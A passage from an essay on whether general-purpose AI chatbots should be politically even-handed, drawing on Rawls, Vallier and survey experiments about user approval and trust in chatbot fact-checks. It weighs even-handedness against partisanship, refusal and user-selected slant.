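Stray and colleagues' remaining reply is that people often disagree about which side has more power, so it is best to start by treating the sides alike. This is their strongest reply when the sides are America's two main parties. As evidence that the other side has more power, Republicans can point to universities and the staff of technology companies, and Democrats can point to wealthy conservative donors and the courts. Opponents of abortion can make the power objection too, since an unborn child cannot answer a survey. If developers gave extra weight to the weaker side, each side would try to prove that it was the weaker one, much as both sides can gain by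 complaining in the earlier model.

But a disagreement about power can have a correct answer. If landlords in a city usually have lawyers in eviction cases and tenants usually don't, it would be odd to assume they are equally powerful. Stray and colleagues themselves accept that counting one side's approval for more may sometimes be productive.

Together, these replies make a good case against favoring, as a general rule, whichever side a company considers weaker, but they do not show that equal treatment is always just. An even-handed chatbot can meet part of the objection by reporting facts about power. An answer about eviction rules should mention who usually has a lawyer, even if landlords dislike it, because the fact is relevant and anyone can check it. The replies are less persuasive for someone who thinks a position is too unjust to deserve a hearing. Some conservatives may feel this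 way about abortion, the issue on which balance reduced approval the most in PARETO.

### Will the peace last?

Both parties might accept an even-handed chatbot only because each fears the other would otherwise control it. John Rawls calls this kind of arrangement a modus vivendi. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he compares it to a treaty between two states that each keep the terms while it suits them, but would pursue their own aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. His historical example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion, so they tolerated each other only while neither was strong enough to win.

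Rawls contrasts this with what he calls stability for the right reasons, in which people support fair terms because their own moral or religious beliefs give them reason to, and keep supporting them if their side becomes stronger. A Catholic who thinks God wants faith to be free has a reason for toleration that does not depend on how many Protestants there are.

PARETO's figures can illustrate how long a truce over chatbots might last. Compared with a balanced response, people's approval was 0.06 higher for an answer that argued their own side and 0.21 lower for one that argued the other. Suppose that whichever party is in power can make the country's main chatbot partisan, and that each party values the chatbot as these ratings suggest. If a party expects to be in power for a share *q* of the time, partisan control is worth

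0.06*q* − 0.21(1 − *q*)

compared with a permanently balanced chatbot. This is negative as long as *q* is below about 0.78. Two parties that expect to alternate in power will both prefer balance, because each dislikes the other's chatbot more than it likes its own. But a party that expects to govern four years in every five will not.

The real threshold could be quite different, since PARETO's sides were not political parties and politicians may care more about winning votes than about users' approval. A company's commitment to even-handedness may be just as conditional. It has a commercial reason to be even-handed while it sells to supporters of both parties, but it would lose that reason if one party's supporters came to provide nearly all its income.

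Kevin Vallier, an American political philosopher, offers a way to base an arrangement on trust without making it a mere truce. In *Must Politics Be War?* (2019), he defends public reason, the idea that the rules a society imposes on people must be justifiable to each of them. He starts from social trust, roughly the expectation that strangers will follow shared moral rules. This trust is well founded only if people follow the rules out of conviction, not just from fear or for advantage, and they can do that only if they have good reason, by their own standards, to accept the rules. A diverse society that values trust should therefore have rules that each member can accept, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

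On this view, people could support even-handed AI for different reasons. A conservative might distrust a small technological elite that wants to guide everyone's opinions. A liberal might care about the equal dignity of users or want unpopular minorities to be heard. A religious believer might value honesty toward opponents. These reasons still hold after a party wins an election, so support based on them should last longer than a truce.

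Vallier is concerned with moral rules and laws that people can't easily escape, whereas anyone can stop using a chatbot. His argument therefore applies less strongly to a commercial product, but more strongly if schools and government offices adopt one system for everybody. Some people will also have no reason of their own to accept balance, perhaps including the PARETO participant who insisted that school vouchers did not have two sides. The argument from trust can therefore avoid Rawls's objection only partly, and only if people come to value even-handedness for more than its advantages.

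One test is whether a company could openly tell both sides why it was being even-handed. It could say, "We will tell both sides facts they dislike. Where you disagree about values, we will make each side's case as well as we can, because we want a source you can all use." It could not say, "We lean left, but we hide it well enough that conservatives trust us," or "We call the 2020 election disputed because some of you would otherwise leave," because both policies depend on at least some users not knowing the reason.

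Some users would dislike even this statement because it doesn't endorse their views. But they could keep trusting the chatbot after reading it, since it describes what they would get. The general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that such candour need not make people dismiss a chatbot. But a company that announces that it needs everyone's trust also shows each faction how to put pressure on it, so it should say at the same time what it will not change in return for trust.

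### Even-handedness and the alternatives

Open partisanship also passes this test, since a partisan chatbot can tell everyone which side it is on. Such a chatbot can be the better choice for a campaign or for a user who wants an ally. It does worse as a source for both sides, because opponents dislike one-sided answers, and Clark and colleagues found that even allies tend to distrust a politicised institution.

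Disclosure also protects users less than we might expect, because people can know about a slant and still believe the mistakes that result from it. In He and colleagues' second experiment, participants had seen examples of their chosen chatbot's outlets, and coloured badges in its answers showed each source's political leaning. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, their trust in that headline still fell by 1.02 points.

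Refusing to answer political questions avoids slanted arguments, and outsiders can easily check it. Stray and colleagues accept refusal as a possible form of neutrality, and it is sensible when a user asks a chatbot whom to vote for. But as a general policy, it leaves people without information or corrections, and a developer could still be biased in choosing which topics to refuse.

A chatbot can also influence people when it doesn't take a position. In He and colleagues' first experiment, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points when a chatbot called them unverifiable, but in the second it rose by 0.19. Readers may take either an "unverifiable" verdict or a refusal as a sign that something is wrong with the claim, though the two are not quite the same.

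Letting users choose a slant respects their wishes more than the other approaches do, but it also separates them along political lines. In He and colleagues' second experiment, most liberals and most conservatives chose the chatbot on their own side, and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one. Across both experiments, the left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88 to 91% of true headlines, compared with 80 to 86% for the right-leaning one. Conservatives who chose their own side's chatbot therefore got somewhat worse information, probably without knowing it.

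Letting people choose their chatbots may have divided them even when the chatbots were right. Liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After both groups saw correct verdicts from chatbots they had chosen, conservatives trusted these headlines less than liberals did. This gap did not appear in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots. The gap was small, and He and colleagues suggest that such gaps may partly reflect conservatives' distrust of fact-checking websites, which the chatbots also cited.

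Imperfect even-handedness is therefore the best default for a general-purpose chatbot, provided accuracy comes first. The other approaches are still useful within that default. A chatbot can decline to endorse a candidate and still write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one, and businesses can use it to build openly partisan products. Users could also choose which side's arguments to read, as long as the choice does not change the facts. A conservative and a liberal would then get different essays about immigration but the same figure for last year's border crossings.
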